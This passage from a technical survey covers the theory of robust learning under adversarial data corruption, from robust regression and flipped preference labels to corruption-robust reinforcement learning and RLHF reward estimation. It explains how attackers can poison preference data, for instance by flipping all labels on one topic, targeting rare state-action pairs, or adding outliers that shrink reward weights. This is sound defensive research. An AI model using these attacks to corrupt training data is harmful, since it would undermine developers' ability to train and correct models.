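The contamination term shrinks extremely slowly, however. At ε = 0.1 and n/d = 10,000, the logarithm is 4.6 and its square root, which divides the term, is 2.15, so the term falls from 0.1σ to 0.046σ. At n/d = 1,000,000, the divisor is 3.03 and the term is 0.033σ, so a hundred times as much data reduces the term by less than a third. With 4,096 features, these ratios require 41 million and 4.1 billion comparisons, and 160,000 comparisons give a divisor of only 1.06.

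The gain comes from extreme inputs. With a single feature, an error of δ in the slope changes the prediction at x by δx. Corrupt labels can shift the median label at any given x by about εσ, which corresponds to a slope error of εσ/x, so the error shrinks as x moves away from zero. The estimator therefore discards the inputs near zero and fits a line to the rest by median regression, which minimises the sum of absolute residuals. With a million observations and ε = 0.1, the recommended cutoff is 2.15 standard deviations, which leaves about 32,000 points. Gaussian data have very few points much further out, so the improvement is only logarithmic. Inputs with heavier tails help more. For Laplace-type inputs, the divisor at n/d = 10,000 would be 4.6 instead of 2.15.

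Robust methods usually give extreme inputs less weight, because an extreme input may be fake. Relying on extreme inputs is safe only if the inputs are known to be clean.

In high dimensions, we can't identify the extreme inputs by their length, just as we couldn't identify outliers that way. The optimal estimator instead considers each direction separately and uses the inputs that are extreme in that direction. Like the Tukey median, it requires a search that is infeasible for large d.

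Probably no fast algorithm can get the same benefit. The paper proves a statistical-query lower bound like those for estimating means. To reach an error δ smaller than ε, an efficient statistical-query algorithm needs a sample of size d raised to a power proportional to (ε/δ)², so halving the error quadruples the exponent. The same barrier holds for algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials of the data, which are also a standard stand-in for fast algorithms.

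Clean inputs make the problem easier to solve in practice. Ordinary median regression, which can be solved quickly as a linear programme, reaches an error of order σ(√(d/n) + ε) when only the labels are corrupt. If the inputs can be corrupt too, its error is unbounded even with one feature, and reaching the same rate requires more elaborate algorithms. So with realistic computing resources, clean inputs allow a simpler method but don't reduce the order of the error.

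Even the theoretical gain requires the corruption rate to be at most ε at every input. If only the average rate is ε, an adversary can concentrate the bad labels on the extreme inputs that the estimator relies on, and the best achievable error returns to order σ(√(d/n) + ε). The rate surely varies in preference data, because annotators make more mistakes on long or technical answers and an attacker would choose which prompts to target.

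### Errors that ignore the inputs

Label errors do far less damage if they have nothing to do with the inputs. Suppose a software fault adds arbitrary amounts to a random 30% of the numerical labels. The amounts may be huge and may all have the same sign, but they don't depend on the features, so they don't favour any particular weights. According to *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, the best achievable error is then of order

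σ√(d/n)/(1−ε),

provided this is small. There is no lasting term. Corrupting half the labels doubles the error, which is the same loss as throwing away three quarters of a clean dataset. With enough data, the weights can be recovered even if 90% of the labels are bad.

Donoho and Montanari's adversary is also limited to errors of this kind. They show that Huber's estimator can still fail if m, the number of observations per parameter, is too small. When m is large, the estimator's variance is finite and its error shrinks as data accumulate.

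Fast algorithms may need more data here too. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination*, study the case in which a share α of the labels is correct and the rest contain errors unrelated to the inputs. With unlimited computing time, about d/α samples are enough to recover the weights exactly, while the best known fast algorithms need about d/α². For 4,096 features and 10% correct labels, that is about 41,000 samples compared with 410,000. The paper proves that efficient statistical-query algorithms can't avoid the 1/α² factor, although its lower bound grows only with √d instead of d.

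The table compares the cases at ε = 0.1 and n/d = 10,000, where the sampling error √(d/n) is 0.01. Errors are in units of σ and omit constants.

| What the adversary controls | Best contamination error | Contamination error of fast algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and labels | 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Labels, with a rate of at most ε at every input | 0.046 | 0.1 |
| Labels, with an average rate of ε | 0.1 | about 0.1 |
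| Label errors unrelated to the inputs | none (sampling error rises to 0.011) | none |

### Random flips of a preference

A preference label has two possible values, so the only possible error is a flip. If the reward is linear in the features, the Bradley–Terry model becomes logistic regression, in which the probability of preferring the first answer is the logistic function of θ·x, where x is the difference between the two answers' features and θ contains the weights.

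The simplest error process flips each label with probability η, regardless of the input. Suppose people truly prefer the first answer with probability p. The record shows the first answer as the winner if they preferred it and the label survived, or if they preferred the second answer and the label flipped. The recorded probability is therefore

p(1−η) + (1−p)η = (1−2η)p + η.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives recorded probability − ½ = (1−2η)(p − ½). Flips pull every preference towards 50% by the same factor. As long as η is below 50%, the majority preference for each pair stays the same. With p = 0.9 and η = 0.3, the recorded probability is 0.66, so the better answer is still more likely to be labeled as preferred.

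The margin, the difference between the two rewards, shrinks much more. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a true probability of 90% corresponds to a margin of 2.2 points, while the recorded 66% corresponds to about 0.7 points. Larger margins shrink by an even greater proportion. Because 30% of the labels are flipped, no recorded probability can exceed 70%, so no fitted margin can exceed 0.85 points. A true margin of 5 points becomes 0.83.

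Flips also make the data less informative. For a closely matched pair, the preference rate's distance from 50% shrinks to 0.4 of its original size, so it takes about 6.25 times as many comparisons (1/0.4²) to detect which answer is better.

Random flips shrink large margins by a greater factor than small ones, which can reverse the order of two answers that nobody compared directly. Shrinking every margin by the same factor would preserve the ranking. Suppose answer A is truly 5 points better than a baseline answer, answer B is 4 points better, and a middling answer is 2 points better. Annotators compare A directly with the baseline, but they compare B only with the middling answer, and the middling answer with the baseline. After 30% random flips, the 5-point margin becomes 0.83 and each 2-point margin becomes 0.63. The reward model would then place B 1.26 points above the baseline and rank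 it above A, even with unlimited data.

In this example, flipping 1% of the labels would leave the order intact, but flipping 2% would reverse it. In real datasets most pairs of answers are never compared, so a reward model has to infer their order from other comparisons. A developer who knows the flip rate η can avoid the problem by fitting the probability of the recorded label, (1−2η)σ(θ·x) + η, instead of σ(θ·x).

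Flips that depend on the input can do more damage. The formula still holds for each pair with its own η, so the majority preference is preserved only if η is below 50% for that pair. A low average error rate doesn't ensure this. If an attacker flips every label on a topic that makes up 1% of the prompts, only 1% of the data is corrupted, but η is 100% on that topic and every preference there is reversed.

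Even a strict limit on the adversary at every input leaves some margins undetermined. Suppose many people judge each pair and the adversary can flip at most 1% of the labels for any pair. If the recorded preference is 50%, the true one is between 49% and 51%, and the margin is within 0.04 points of zero. If the recorded preference is 99%, the true one is between 98% and 100%, so the margin is at least about 3.9 points but has no upper bound. An error of order ε in the probabilities can therefore correspond to an error of any size in the rewards, and the uncertainty is greatest for pairs on which nearly everyone agrees.

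### Outliers that erase the signal

*Robust inference with binary data* (Victoria-Feser, 2002) finds that standard logistic regression can be misleading if some labels are wrong or some inputs are extreme. The worst case is a wrong label on an extreme input. The loss on a mislabelled comparison grows with the margin that the model assigns to it, and that margin grows with the size of the input x. A model with large weights therefore has a very large loss on such a comparison, and the easiest way to reduce that loss is to shrink the weights.

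In least squares, one added outlier can drive the estimate to infinity. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002) prove in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator* that added outliers can never do this in logistic regression, as long as no weights separate the two classes perfectly in the original data. But they also prove that with d features, 2d added points are enough to drive all the weights as close to zero as the adversary likes. Later papers call this implosion breakdown.

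The proof places two points very far out along each feature's axis, with identical inputs and opposite labels. If the model's weights aren't close to zero, either it makes a confident prediction at one of these inputs, where one of the two labels contradicts it and adds a large loss, or the intercept cancels the prediction there and the model badly misclassifies some of the original data. With all weights at zero, the model predicts 50% everywhere, and its loss is only log 2, or 0.69, per point. If the added points are far enough out, this loss is lower than the loss with weights that aren't close to zero.

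For 4,096 features, the construction needs 8,192 points, which is 4.9% of the enlarged dataset if the original has 160,000. The number of points doesn't depend on the size of the original dataset, so their share falls towards zero as that dataset grows. Often far fewer points are needed. Croux and colleagues added a single mislabelled point to a classic medical dataset with 39 observations and two features. As they moved the point further out, both weights fell from about 5 towards zero, and classification accuracy came close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

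Wrong labels alone can't cause complete implosion. Whatever its label, a comparison contributes a gradient no longer than x, so an attacker who can only flip labels is limited by how extreme the genuine inputs are. An attacker who writes the prompts and answers has more freedom, but the network turns that text into features whose size is usually limited. Partial shrinkage is a more realistic danger for a reward model than weights of exactly zero.

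If all the weights shrink by the same factor, the ranking of answers stays the same, but the differences in reward between them shrink by that factor. In the standard RLHF objective, cutting rewards to a third has the same effect as tripling the KL penalty coefficient β, so the policy stays closer to the starting model.

Implosion is hard to notice. When logistic weights explode, their standard errors do too, but Croux and colleagues point out that implosion gives no such warning. The fitted model looks like an ordinary model of people with weak preferences. In *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion*, Chi and Scott (2018) simulated one relevant feature among 999 irrelevant ones and used the Lasso, a method that sets small weights to zero. When they added five or ten outliers, the relevant feature's weight shrank until it was hard to distinguish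 from the weights of the irrelevant features, so the Lasso could easily miss it.

The classical breakdown point also misses implosion, where the estimate goes to zero, because zero is finite. Davies and Gather observe in *Breakdown and Groups* (2005) that in logistic regression, even an estimator that always returns zero has the highest possible breakdown point. Croux and colleagues therefore count an estimate as broken if it goes to either infinity or zero.

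Croux and colleagues use one simple remedy: they estimate the centre and spread of the inputs robustly and give no weight to points far outside that spread. In simulations with 100 clean points and 11 mislabelled extreme ones, this removed almost all of the bias. But when only the labels are corrupt, it discards the most informative inputs, so the right treatment of an extreme input depends on whether that input can be trusted.

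Chi and Scott change the loss instead, minimising the squared difference between the label (0 or 1) and the predicted probability. This loss never exceeds 1 for a single point. If the model scores the losing answer ten points higher, the logistic loss is about 10 and theirs is about 1. A label that strongly contradicts the model then has almost no influence on training, which helps if the label is wrong but hurts if the model is wrong. The loss also isn't convex, so an optimiser may settle on a suboptimal solution.

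Robust methods don't always work well with many features. In the experiments of *Robust and Sparse Generalized Linear Models for High-Dimensional Data* (2026), an established robust version of logistic regression that trims the points with the largest losses often had larger errors than the ordinary Lasso. The paper's own estimator had the smallest errors in nearly all contaminated settings.

The theory is more encouraging. *Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes* (2026) considers models that pass a linear score through a curve, as logistic regression does, under strong contamination of both inputs and labels. Its nearly linear-time algorithm has an error of order σ√ε, where σ is the noise level. For Gaussian noise, the optimal error is of order σε log(1/ε), but the known method that reaches it has no running-time guarantee. At ε = 1%, these errors are about 0.1σ and 0.05σ, ignoring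 constants. With enough data, neither grows with the dimension.

Croux and colleagues' theorem assumes that the two classes overlap, meaning that no weights reproduce every label. An attacker who replaces points instead of adding them can remove the overlap, and the weights then go to infinity for any sensible estimator. If a model has more parameters than comparisons, there may be no overlap to begin with. A linear model with at least as many features as comparisons can generally reproduce any set of labels, including flipped ones, and large neural networks often can too. The logistic loss then has no minimum at finite weights, and the fitted margins keep growing on both correct and flipped labels until training stops or a penalty limits them.

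## What has been proved for tabular reinforcement learning with corrupted data?

In a tabular decision problem, each state–action pair has its own expected reward, which the learner can estimate only from records of that pair. A regression model instead fits one set of weights to all the data, so every record helps determine every prediction. Corruption can do much more damage in the tabular case, because an adversary can aim all of it at one pair.

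The central results concern offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner must choose a policy from a fixed dataset without trying any actions. Each record contains a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with a dataset of N such records under strong contamination, no method can guarantee a suboptimality gap below the order of dHε, where d is the number of state–action pairs and H is the number of steps in an episode.

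### The attack on the rarest pair

The d pairs share the dataset between them, so at least one pair accounts for no more than 1/d of the records. Call it the rare pair. The proof compares two worlds:

- In world A, some other pair (the steady pair) pays a reward of 1 with probability dε/2 each time the agent uses it. All other pairs pay nothing.
- World B is the same, except that the rare pair pays 1 with probability dε, twice as often as the steady pair.

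In world B, the rare pair has at most N/d records, and a share dε of them, or about εN records, show a reward. The adversary has just enough budget to change all of these rewards to zero, which makes the dataset look exactly like one from world A. The counts vary by chance, but the attack works with probability at least 1/4.

Suppose the agent can reach either pair within half an episode and then repeat it until the end (Zhang and colleagues arrange the states in a tree to allow this). Going to the wrong pair reduces the reward by dε/2 per step in either world. Because the data look the same in both worlds, the learner goes to the rare pair with the same probability q in each. On average, it loses q × dε/2 per remaining step in world A and (1−q) × dε/2 in world B. These losses add up to dε/2, so at least one is dε/4 or more. Over the remaining H/2 steps, the learner therefore loses at least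 dHε/8 on average in one of the worlds.

With 1,000 pairs and a million records spread evenly, each pair has 1,000 records. An adversary who controls 0.1% of the data can replace 1,000 records, enough to replace all the records for one pair. Here dε = 1, so the steady pair yields a point half the time and the rare pair yields one either always or never. If ten steps remain when the agent arrives, a wrong choice loses five of a possible ten points in world B and all five available points in world A. With a billion records, the adversary could replace a million, which is again all the data for one pair, so the learner would be no better off.

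An adversary that controls only 0.01% of the data can hide a rare state-action pair that gives a reward 10% of the time, and a wrong choice loses 0.05 in reward per step. The adversary needs to control less data when the data are uneven. If the rarest pair has ten records in a million, the adversary needs only those ten, or 0.001% of the data.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the bound holds even for a simple attack in which the adversary changes only rewards and knows how often each pair tends to appear, but not the actual dataset. It also holds if the learner chooses how to divide the records among the pairs, as long as it chooses before knowing anything about the rewards.

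### Why the dimension comes back

Good robust methods for estimating a mean have an error that doesn't grow with the dimension. Each clean data point has a value in every direction, so if 1% of the points are bad, 99% of the evidence in any direction is still good. But in a table with 1,000 pairs, a record of one pair contains no information about the rewards of the other 999. The learner has to solve 1,000 separate estimation problems, and the contamination model limits only the total number of bad records across all of them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a multi-task effect. The adversary can concentrate on one task and raise the contamination there from ε to dε.

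The average error can stay small, as in the earlier example of one overrated answer. If the learner's estimate is off by 1 on a pair with 0.1% of the records and correct everywhere else, its mean squared error is 0.001. That equals ε, so it would satisfy a robust regression guarantee, but the one wrong entry can determine what the agent does for the whole episode.

This lower bound doesn't apply directly to a neural reward model, because the proof needs pairs that the rest of the data give no information about. A reward model trained on many comparisons about French history has some evidence about any one question on French history, even if an attacker has rewritten every comparison on that question. Preference data may have something similar to the pairs in the proof, such as a specialised topic where good answers look unlike good answers elsewhere, but then d would be the number of such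 topics, not the number of prompts or parameters.

### Robust value iteration

Zhang and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes close to the lower bound when the data are good enough. It is a robust version of least-squares value iteration, which works backwards from the end of the episode. At the last step, the algorithm uses robust regression to fit the rewards to the features. At each earlier step, it fits the reward plus the estimated value of the next state in the same way. The policy picks the action with the highest estimated value at each step. The algorithm uses a separate part of the dataset for each step, so that errors in the estimates for later steps are independent of the data for earlier ones.

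The robust regression is needed only if a corrupt reward can be arbitrarily large. In the published version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary least squares meets their requirements when all rewards lie between 0 and 1. One bad record then can't change the fit much, and the damage depends on how many bad records a state-action pair has.

The first guarantee assumes full coverage, which means that ξ, the measure of how well the data cover the least-represented direction, is above zero. In a table, ξ is simply the share of records that belong to the rarest pair. With unlimited data, the suboptimality gap is at most of order

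(σ + H)H²ε/ξ,

where σ is the noise in the rewards. In a table, ε/ξ is the largest share of the rarest pair's records that the adversary could have corrupted. The best possible ξ is 1/d, and for small σ the bound is then of order H³dε. This matches the lower bound in d and ε but is larger by a factor of H². With 1,000 pairs and ten steps, the bound falls below the maximum possible reward of 10 only when ε is under 0.001%, if one ignores constants.

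Full coverage is a strong assumption, because real datasets usually leave many actions almost untried. The second guarantee needs only partial coverage, and compares the learned policy with any policy whose behaviour the data represent reasonably well, as measured by the relative condition number κ. In the tabular setting, κ is the largest ratio of how often the comparison policy visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data. If the policy spends 10% of its time on a pair with 1% of the records, κ is at least 10. Pairs that the policy never visits don't affect κ.

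With partial coverage, the learner has to be pessimistic, so it subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of each action. In a table the penalty is roughly H√(ε/ν), where ν is the state-action pair's share of the records. In a one-step problem with rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01%, the penalty is 0.1 for a pair with 1% of the records, 0.32 for a pair with 0.1% and 1 for a pair with 0.01%. An adversary can inflate a pair's average reward by at most ε/ν, or by 1 if that is smaller. The penalty is always at least that large, so the attack on the rare pair can't make the learner choose that pair. The learner will also ignore a rare action that is excellent, but this is consistent with the guarantee, because a policy that relies on such an action has a large κ.

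The resulting gap is of order H²d√(κε), or H²√(dκε) if the size of the true weights doesn't grow with d. With one step, κ = 1 and 1,000 pairs, the smaller bound is informative only when ε is below 0.1%, and the larger only when ε is below 0.0001%.

The guarantee also depends on √ε, while the lower bound depends on ε, and Zhang and colleagues do not close this gap. An older penalty, Hε/ν, is smaller for pairs that make up more than a share ε of the data. At ε = 1% and ν = 10%, it is 0.1H, compared with 0.32H for the new one. But its equivalent for linear problems becomes extremely large when the data barely cover some direction. In a simulation with three features and a million records, Zhang and colleagues compared both penalties with the largest error that corruption could cause. The old penalty was close to that error when coverage was good and far above it when coverage was poor. The new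 one was looser when coverage was good but remained bounded as coverage worsened.

### When ε is unknown

The pessimistic algorithm has to know ε, or a close upper bound on it, to set the penalty. Zhang and colleagues use a problem with one decision and two actions to prove that this requirement is unavoidable under partial coverage.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records. Action 1 appears in 100 of them and paid 1 every time. Action 2 appears in 9,900 and paid 1 half the time. Two explanations fit:

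- The data are clean, and action 1 always pays.
- Action 1 never pays, and an adversary who controls 1% of the data rewrote all 100 of its records.

A method that finds the best action whenever the data are clean must choose action 1 here. If the second explanation is true, action 1 earns nothing, while action 2 would have earned 0.5 on average. A larger dataset with the same proportions is equally ambiguous. The general theorem is that, for any ε up to one half, every method whose error vanishes on clean data has some problem in which corrupted data make it lose at least 0.5 with probability at least 1/4.

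The method fails in this case even though coverage is excellent. The best policy under the second explanation always takes action 2, which has 99% of the records, so κ is about 1.01. If the learner were given the correct ε of 1%, it would penalise action 1 by about 1 and action 2 by about 0.1, and would correctly choose action 2. If the data were clean, that choice would be 0.5 worse than optimal. The learner's choice therefore depends on the assumed value of ε, which it cannot check from the dataset.

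When estimating a mean, not knowing ε mainly makes the estimate hard to certify, but in this example it can lead to the wrong decision. This doesn't contradict the full-coverage guarantee, which doesn't require knowing ε, because ξ is 1% here and the guarantee of order ε/ξ is already vacuous.

### Collecting fresh data

An online learner, which can act and observe the results, can solve the two-action puzzle by trying action 1 in half of its episodes. An adversary who can corrupt 1% of all episodes can then corrupt at most 2% of those that use action 1. If action 1 never gives a reward, it would appear to give one in at most 2% of those episodes.

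Online theorems usually bound the regret, which is the total reward lost during learning compared with always following the best policy. They often measure corruption by the number of corrupted episodes, C, instead of the fraction. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) gave the first such guarantees for an adversary who can change both rewards and transitions. The learner doesn't need to know C.

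Standard exploration methods are vulnerable because they favour actions that could still be best, given the data so far. If the adversary corrupts the first few episodes, a good action can look so bad that the learner hardly ever tries it again. Another approach is to sample all remaining actions evenly and eliminate the bad ones, but Lykouris and colleagues show that the regret of a naive version grows exponentially with episode length. Their algorithm runs several learners in parallel, and the slower ones, which tolerate more corruption, correct the mistakes of the faster ones, which are more easily misled by corrupted data.

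In their regret bound, the number of corrupted episodes multiplies the regret of learning without corruption. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) replaced this product with a sum, but its algorithm is too slow to run on large problems. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, then obtained regret of order √T + C in T episodes with an efficient tabular algorithm. It also runs several learners, each of which assumes a different amount of corruption, and selects among them based on their results.

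The table shows the average loss per episode that these bounds allow over a million episodes, as a share of the largest possible reward. It leaves out constants, logarithms and all dependence on the number of states, actions, features and steps.

| Result | Regret bound | 100 corrupt episodes (0.01%) | 10,000 corrupt episodes (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues, tabular | (1 + C)√T + C² | 11% | vacuous |
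| *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms*, tabular | √T + C² | 1.1% | vacuous |
| Wei and colleagues, linear, efficient | √((1 + C)T) | 1.0% | 10% |
| Wei and colleagues, tabular | √T + C | 0.1% | 1.1% |

The bound in the last row is weaker than it looks because it omits some factors. For the tabular learners that Wei and colleagues build on, corruption adds a term of order SA·C to the regret bound, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruption and Its Application to Block MDP* (2021) obtains the same term for a learner that knows C, and proves a matching lower bound. With 1,000 state-action pairs, this term exceeds the total reward available once more than 0.1% of episodes are corrupt, the same threshold as in the offline example.

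The lower-bound proof in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) shows how the number of actions affects the bound. Suppose the learner has d actions to choose from at some state, and an adversary can make up to C corruptions. In the first dC/2 visits to that state, the learner can try each action only C/2 times on average, so the adversary can disguise the best one. With 100 actions and 1,000 corruptions, the learner may need around 50,000 visits before it has useful evidence about which action is best.

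An online learner incurs this loss while it explores, but its final policy need not be as bad as an offline learner's. The learner can drop clearly inferior actions and use its remaining episodes on a few contenders, and the adversary then needs a much larger budget to mislead it about any of them. The best lower bound on the final policy's suboptimality that Zhang and colleagues knew of in 2021 was of order Hε, with no factor of d, but no algorithm had matched it without additional help.

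### Starting in the right places

In *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, an earlier paper by the same team, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) helped the learner by letting it begin its episodes from a distribution that covers the situations the best policy would meet. The learner could then tolerate corruption in a constant fraction of all episodes, whereas under the bounds above that contain C², the tolerable fraction shrinks to zero as T grows.

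The method studied is natural policy gradient. The learner runs a batch of episodes with its current policy, uses linear regression to estimate the long-run value of each action, and shifts the policy towards the actions with higher estimates. It then repeats the process with fresh episodes from the new policy. A reward t steps ahead is discounted by a factor of γᵗ, and 1/(1−γ) serves as the horizon, which is ten steps at γ = 0.9.

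If corrupt rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the method finds a tabular policy whose gap is at most of order

√(Aκε/(1−γ)⁵),

where κ now compares the best policy's visits with the starting distribution. The number of states doesn't appear, and the learner doesn't need to know ε. The proof requires only that the value estimates are accurate on average over the situations that the best policy visits. If a situation matters to that policy, the starting distribution includes it often, and the adversary can't cheaply take over its data. If the adversary lures the learner towards a bad action, the learner's next batch will contain more episodes with that action.

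This guarantee is still useful only under strict conditions. With two actions, κ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is below the maximum value of 10 only if ε is under 0.05%, ignoring constants. The bound also grows with the number of actions, so it would be useless for a language model if each possible answer counted as an action. Choosing a good starting distribution also requires some knowledge of what the best policy does. When Zhang and colleagues made the learner find its own starting points, the bound rose to order d²ε^(1/7), which is vacuous at ε = 1% with as few as two features.

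When corrupt rewards can be of unlimited size, ordinary regression is replaced with a method that filters out records whose gradients look suspicious, much as the filter for estimating a mean removes suspicious points. The gap is then of order ε^(1/4) instead of √ε. At ε = 1%, that is 0.32 instead of 0.1, before multiplying by the other factors.

They also tested a neural version on six simulated robot-control tasks, where the assumptions of the theorems don't hold. The attacker controlled 1% of episodes, reversed the sign of their rewards and multiplied them by up to 64. Under the strongest attack, a standard policy-gradient method failed completely on every task, while the filtered version did about as well as the standard one did on clean data. In a separate test with a multiplier of 100, the standard method taught a simulated cheetah to run backwards. But on the hardest task, multipliers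 up to four didn't affect the standard method, and the filter caught a larger share of the bad data as the multiplier rose. Most of the benefit therefore came from resisting very large false rewards, which an attacker can't create with preference labels because they can only be flipped.

### When the adversary can't choose its targets

Some recent results avoid the factor of d in the lower bound by restricting which data the adversary can corrupt. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) assumes that the reward at each step is corrupted with probability ε, and that the adversary can replace a corrupted reward with any value. This probability doesn't depend on which state-action pair the agent has just used, so every pair has about the same share of corrupted rewards, and the adversary can't concentrate the corruption on a rare pair. It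 also can't change the states or transitions.

Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of every state-action pair and updates one entry after each step. The robust version stores all past rewards for each pair and replaces the latest reward with a trimmed mean of them. It uses half of the stored rewards to set cutoffs for extreme values, then averages the rewards in the other half that fall within those cutoffs. A second check discards any implausibly large average, which protects the learner in the rare cases where trimming fails.

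With unlimited data, the largest error in the value estimates is at most of order

σ√ε/(λ(1−γ)),

where λ is the share of steps that the agent spends on its least-used pair. Maity and Mitra also prove a lower bound of order σ√ε/(1−γ). The square root arises because they assume only that the rewards have bounded variance, as in the corresponding result for means.

The two bounds differ by a factor of 1/λ, which is at least the number of pairs. For 1,000 pairs, ε = 1%, σ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the lower bound is about 1 and the upper bound is at least 1,000, although no value can exceed about 10 if average rewards are at most 1. The factor probably comes from the analysis of this algorithm rather than from corruption itself. Maity and Mitra show that, after enough visits, the estimated reward of every pair is within order σ√ε of the truth, without a factor of 1/λ. Errors of that size in all the rewards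 can change a discounted value by at most σ√ε/(1−γ). An algorithm that first estimated the rewards accurately, estimated the uncorrupted transitions separately and then computed the values should therefore avoid the factor.

If the clean rewards have no noise, corruption has no lasting effect. Even if ε is 40%, more than half of the rewards recorded for each pair are then exactly right, so their median is the true reward. In the attack on the rarest pair, by contrast, 0.1% corruption was enough to destroy all information about one entry.

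As in regression, capping the corruption rate everywhere gives better guarantees than capping only its average, but the difference is much larger in the tabular setting. Maity and Mitra's algorithm requires λ and an upper bound on ε as inputs, though a modified version doesn't require the size or variance of the clean rewards.

### When only a few features matter

Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, keep the stronger adversary, who can rewrite an ε share of whole trajectories, and restrict the decision problem instead. They assume a linear problem with d features, of which only s, unknown to the learner, affect the rewards and transitions. The number of features may exceed the number of trajectories, and then the earlier offline guarantees are vacuous even for clean data.

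Under full coverage, Tran and colleagues obtain a gap of order H³s√ε/ξ. They limit each feature to between −1 and 1, instead of limiting the length of the whole feature vector, so ξ no longer has to shrink as d grows. If the features are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability, ξ is 1. With features scaled this way, they put the earlier guarantee of Zhang and colleagues at order H²√d·ε/ξ. Ignoring the factors of H, the sparse bound is smaller only when d exceeds s²/ε, which is 10,000 for ten relevant features and ε = 1%. The sparse guarantee still needs much less data, because its sampling error grows with s and only logarithmically with d.

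Partial coverage requires an algorithm other than robust value iteration, which subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of every action in every state. Because the relevant features are unknown, the penalty has to allow for errors in any small group of features. The worst group differs from state to state, and guarding against all of them makes the penalties so large that the guarantee becomes useless.

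Tran and colleagues avoid this with an actor–critic method. The actor proposes a policy, and the critic searches for the lowest value that policy could have at the starting state, given the data and the allowed corruption. The actor then adjusts its policy, and the process repeats. Because the policy is fixed before the critic evaluates it, the critic needs to be pessimistic only about that policy's total value, not about every action separately.

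With enough data, the gap is of order H³√(κsε). For one step (H = 1), with κ = 1, s = 10 and ε = 1%, this is 0.32. Replacing s with all 4,096 features would give 6.4. But the regression method behind this result must search over possible groups of features, which takes too long when d is large. A faster regression method raises the gap to order H³√(κs)·ε^(1/4), or about 1.0 in the same example. Even with the faster method, the critic must still search for a sparse solution, and no efficient algorithm is known for that search.

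The sparse result is consistent with the lower bound of order dHε. In a table, every state-action pair has its own feature, and each feature determines where the agent goes next, so all of them are relevant and s equals d. For learned features, sparsity also depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the feature space can make a reward that depended on one feature depend on all 4,096, even though a linear model can represent the same rewards before and after.

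## Do the guarantees extend to rewards learned from human preferences?

The theorems on tabular and linear problems assume that the data contain numerical rewards. Preference data contain only choices between two trajectories, so the learner has to infer the reward before it can plan, and corruption can damage both steps. Mandal and colleagues published the first guarantees for this setting in 2025 and revised them in July 2026. Their guarantees allow an attacker to change the trajectories' features as well as the preference labels.

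The guarantees extend to rewards learned from human preferences if the reward is linear in known features. But reward models have so many features that the bounds are far too large to be informative.

### Estimating the reward

Mandal and colleagues' basic method has five steps:

1. Split the data into three parts. For each comparison in the first two, compute x, the difference between the two trajectories' features.
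2. Use the first part to estimate robustly how much x varies in each direction.
3. Rescale the differences in the second part so that clean data would have variance 1 in every direction (this is called whitening), then run the filter for robust means on them.
4. Fit the reward weights to the remaining comparisons by trimmed maximum likelihood.
5. Run robust value iteration on the third part, with the fitted reward in place of recorded rewards.

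At ε = 1%, whitening with the covariance method that Mandal and colleagues cite requires a sample that grows at least as fast as d⁴, where d is the number of features. For 4,096 features, that is about 280 trillion comparisons.

Reward models are usually trained by maximum likelihood, which uses every comparison. Trimmed maximum likelihood may ignore an ε share of the comparisons, and it chooses which ones together with the weights. Finding the best combination is hard in general, so the algorithm alternates between dropping the comparisons that are least probable under the current weights and refitting the weights to the rest. It stops when the fit improves by less than ε², which at ε = 1% takes at most on the order of 10,000 rounds. The result may not be the best combination, but Mandal and colleagues prove that it is good enough for their bound.

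### Choosing a policy cautiously

If the data cover every direction well, the fitted weights are close to the true ones and the learner can plan with them directly. If some directions have poor coverage, the learner again has to be pessimistic. Mandal and colleagues therefore keep a confidence set of every reward that explains the data nearly as well as the fitted one. They find the reward in this set whose best policy improves least on a reference policy, and return that best policy. They need the reference because preferences reveal only differences in reward.

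This search is feasible because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the reward weights. The value of the best policy is therefore a maximum of linear functions, which is convex, and a learner can minimise a convex function by repeatedly stepping downhill. One version of the method estimates the slope by changing the weights slightly at random and rerunning robust value iteration. For a single decision, it needs on the order of d⁵/ε³ runs, or about 10²⁴ at d = 4,096 and ε = 1%. A later version computes the slope directly, since it equals the average features that the best policy visits, and needs only about 1/ε runs, or 100.

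The width of the confidence set is a more serious problem. The set contains any reward whose average log-loss is at most 6εH√d, plus a term for sampling error, above the fitted reward's. For one decision and the same ε and d, 6εH√d is 3.84. A reward that scores every answer zero has a loss of 0.69, so the set always contains it. If the chosen answers score on average less than 3.84 points above the rejected ones, the set also contains the fitted reward with its sign reversed.

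No policy improves on the reference policy under the zero reward, so this reward is as pessimistic as any in the set. Every policy is also optimal under it, so the method has no basis for choosing among them. A developer could use a smaller tolerance, but the proof would no longer apply. Clean data wouldn't solve the problem at realistic dataset sizes either, because the sampling term alone is about 0.8 with 160,000 comparisons.

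### What the theorems assume

The features must be known and fixed before learning starts, which excludes reward models that developers fine-tune in the usual way.

The true reward must be exactly linear in these features. Mandal and colleagues note that nonlinear rewards would need new proofs because the search for a cautious policy relies on convexity. People's choices must also follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the difference between two rewards must be bounded.

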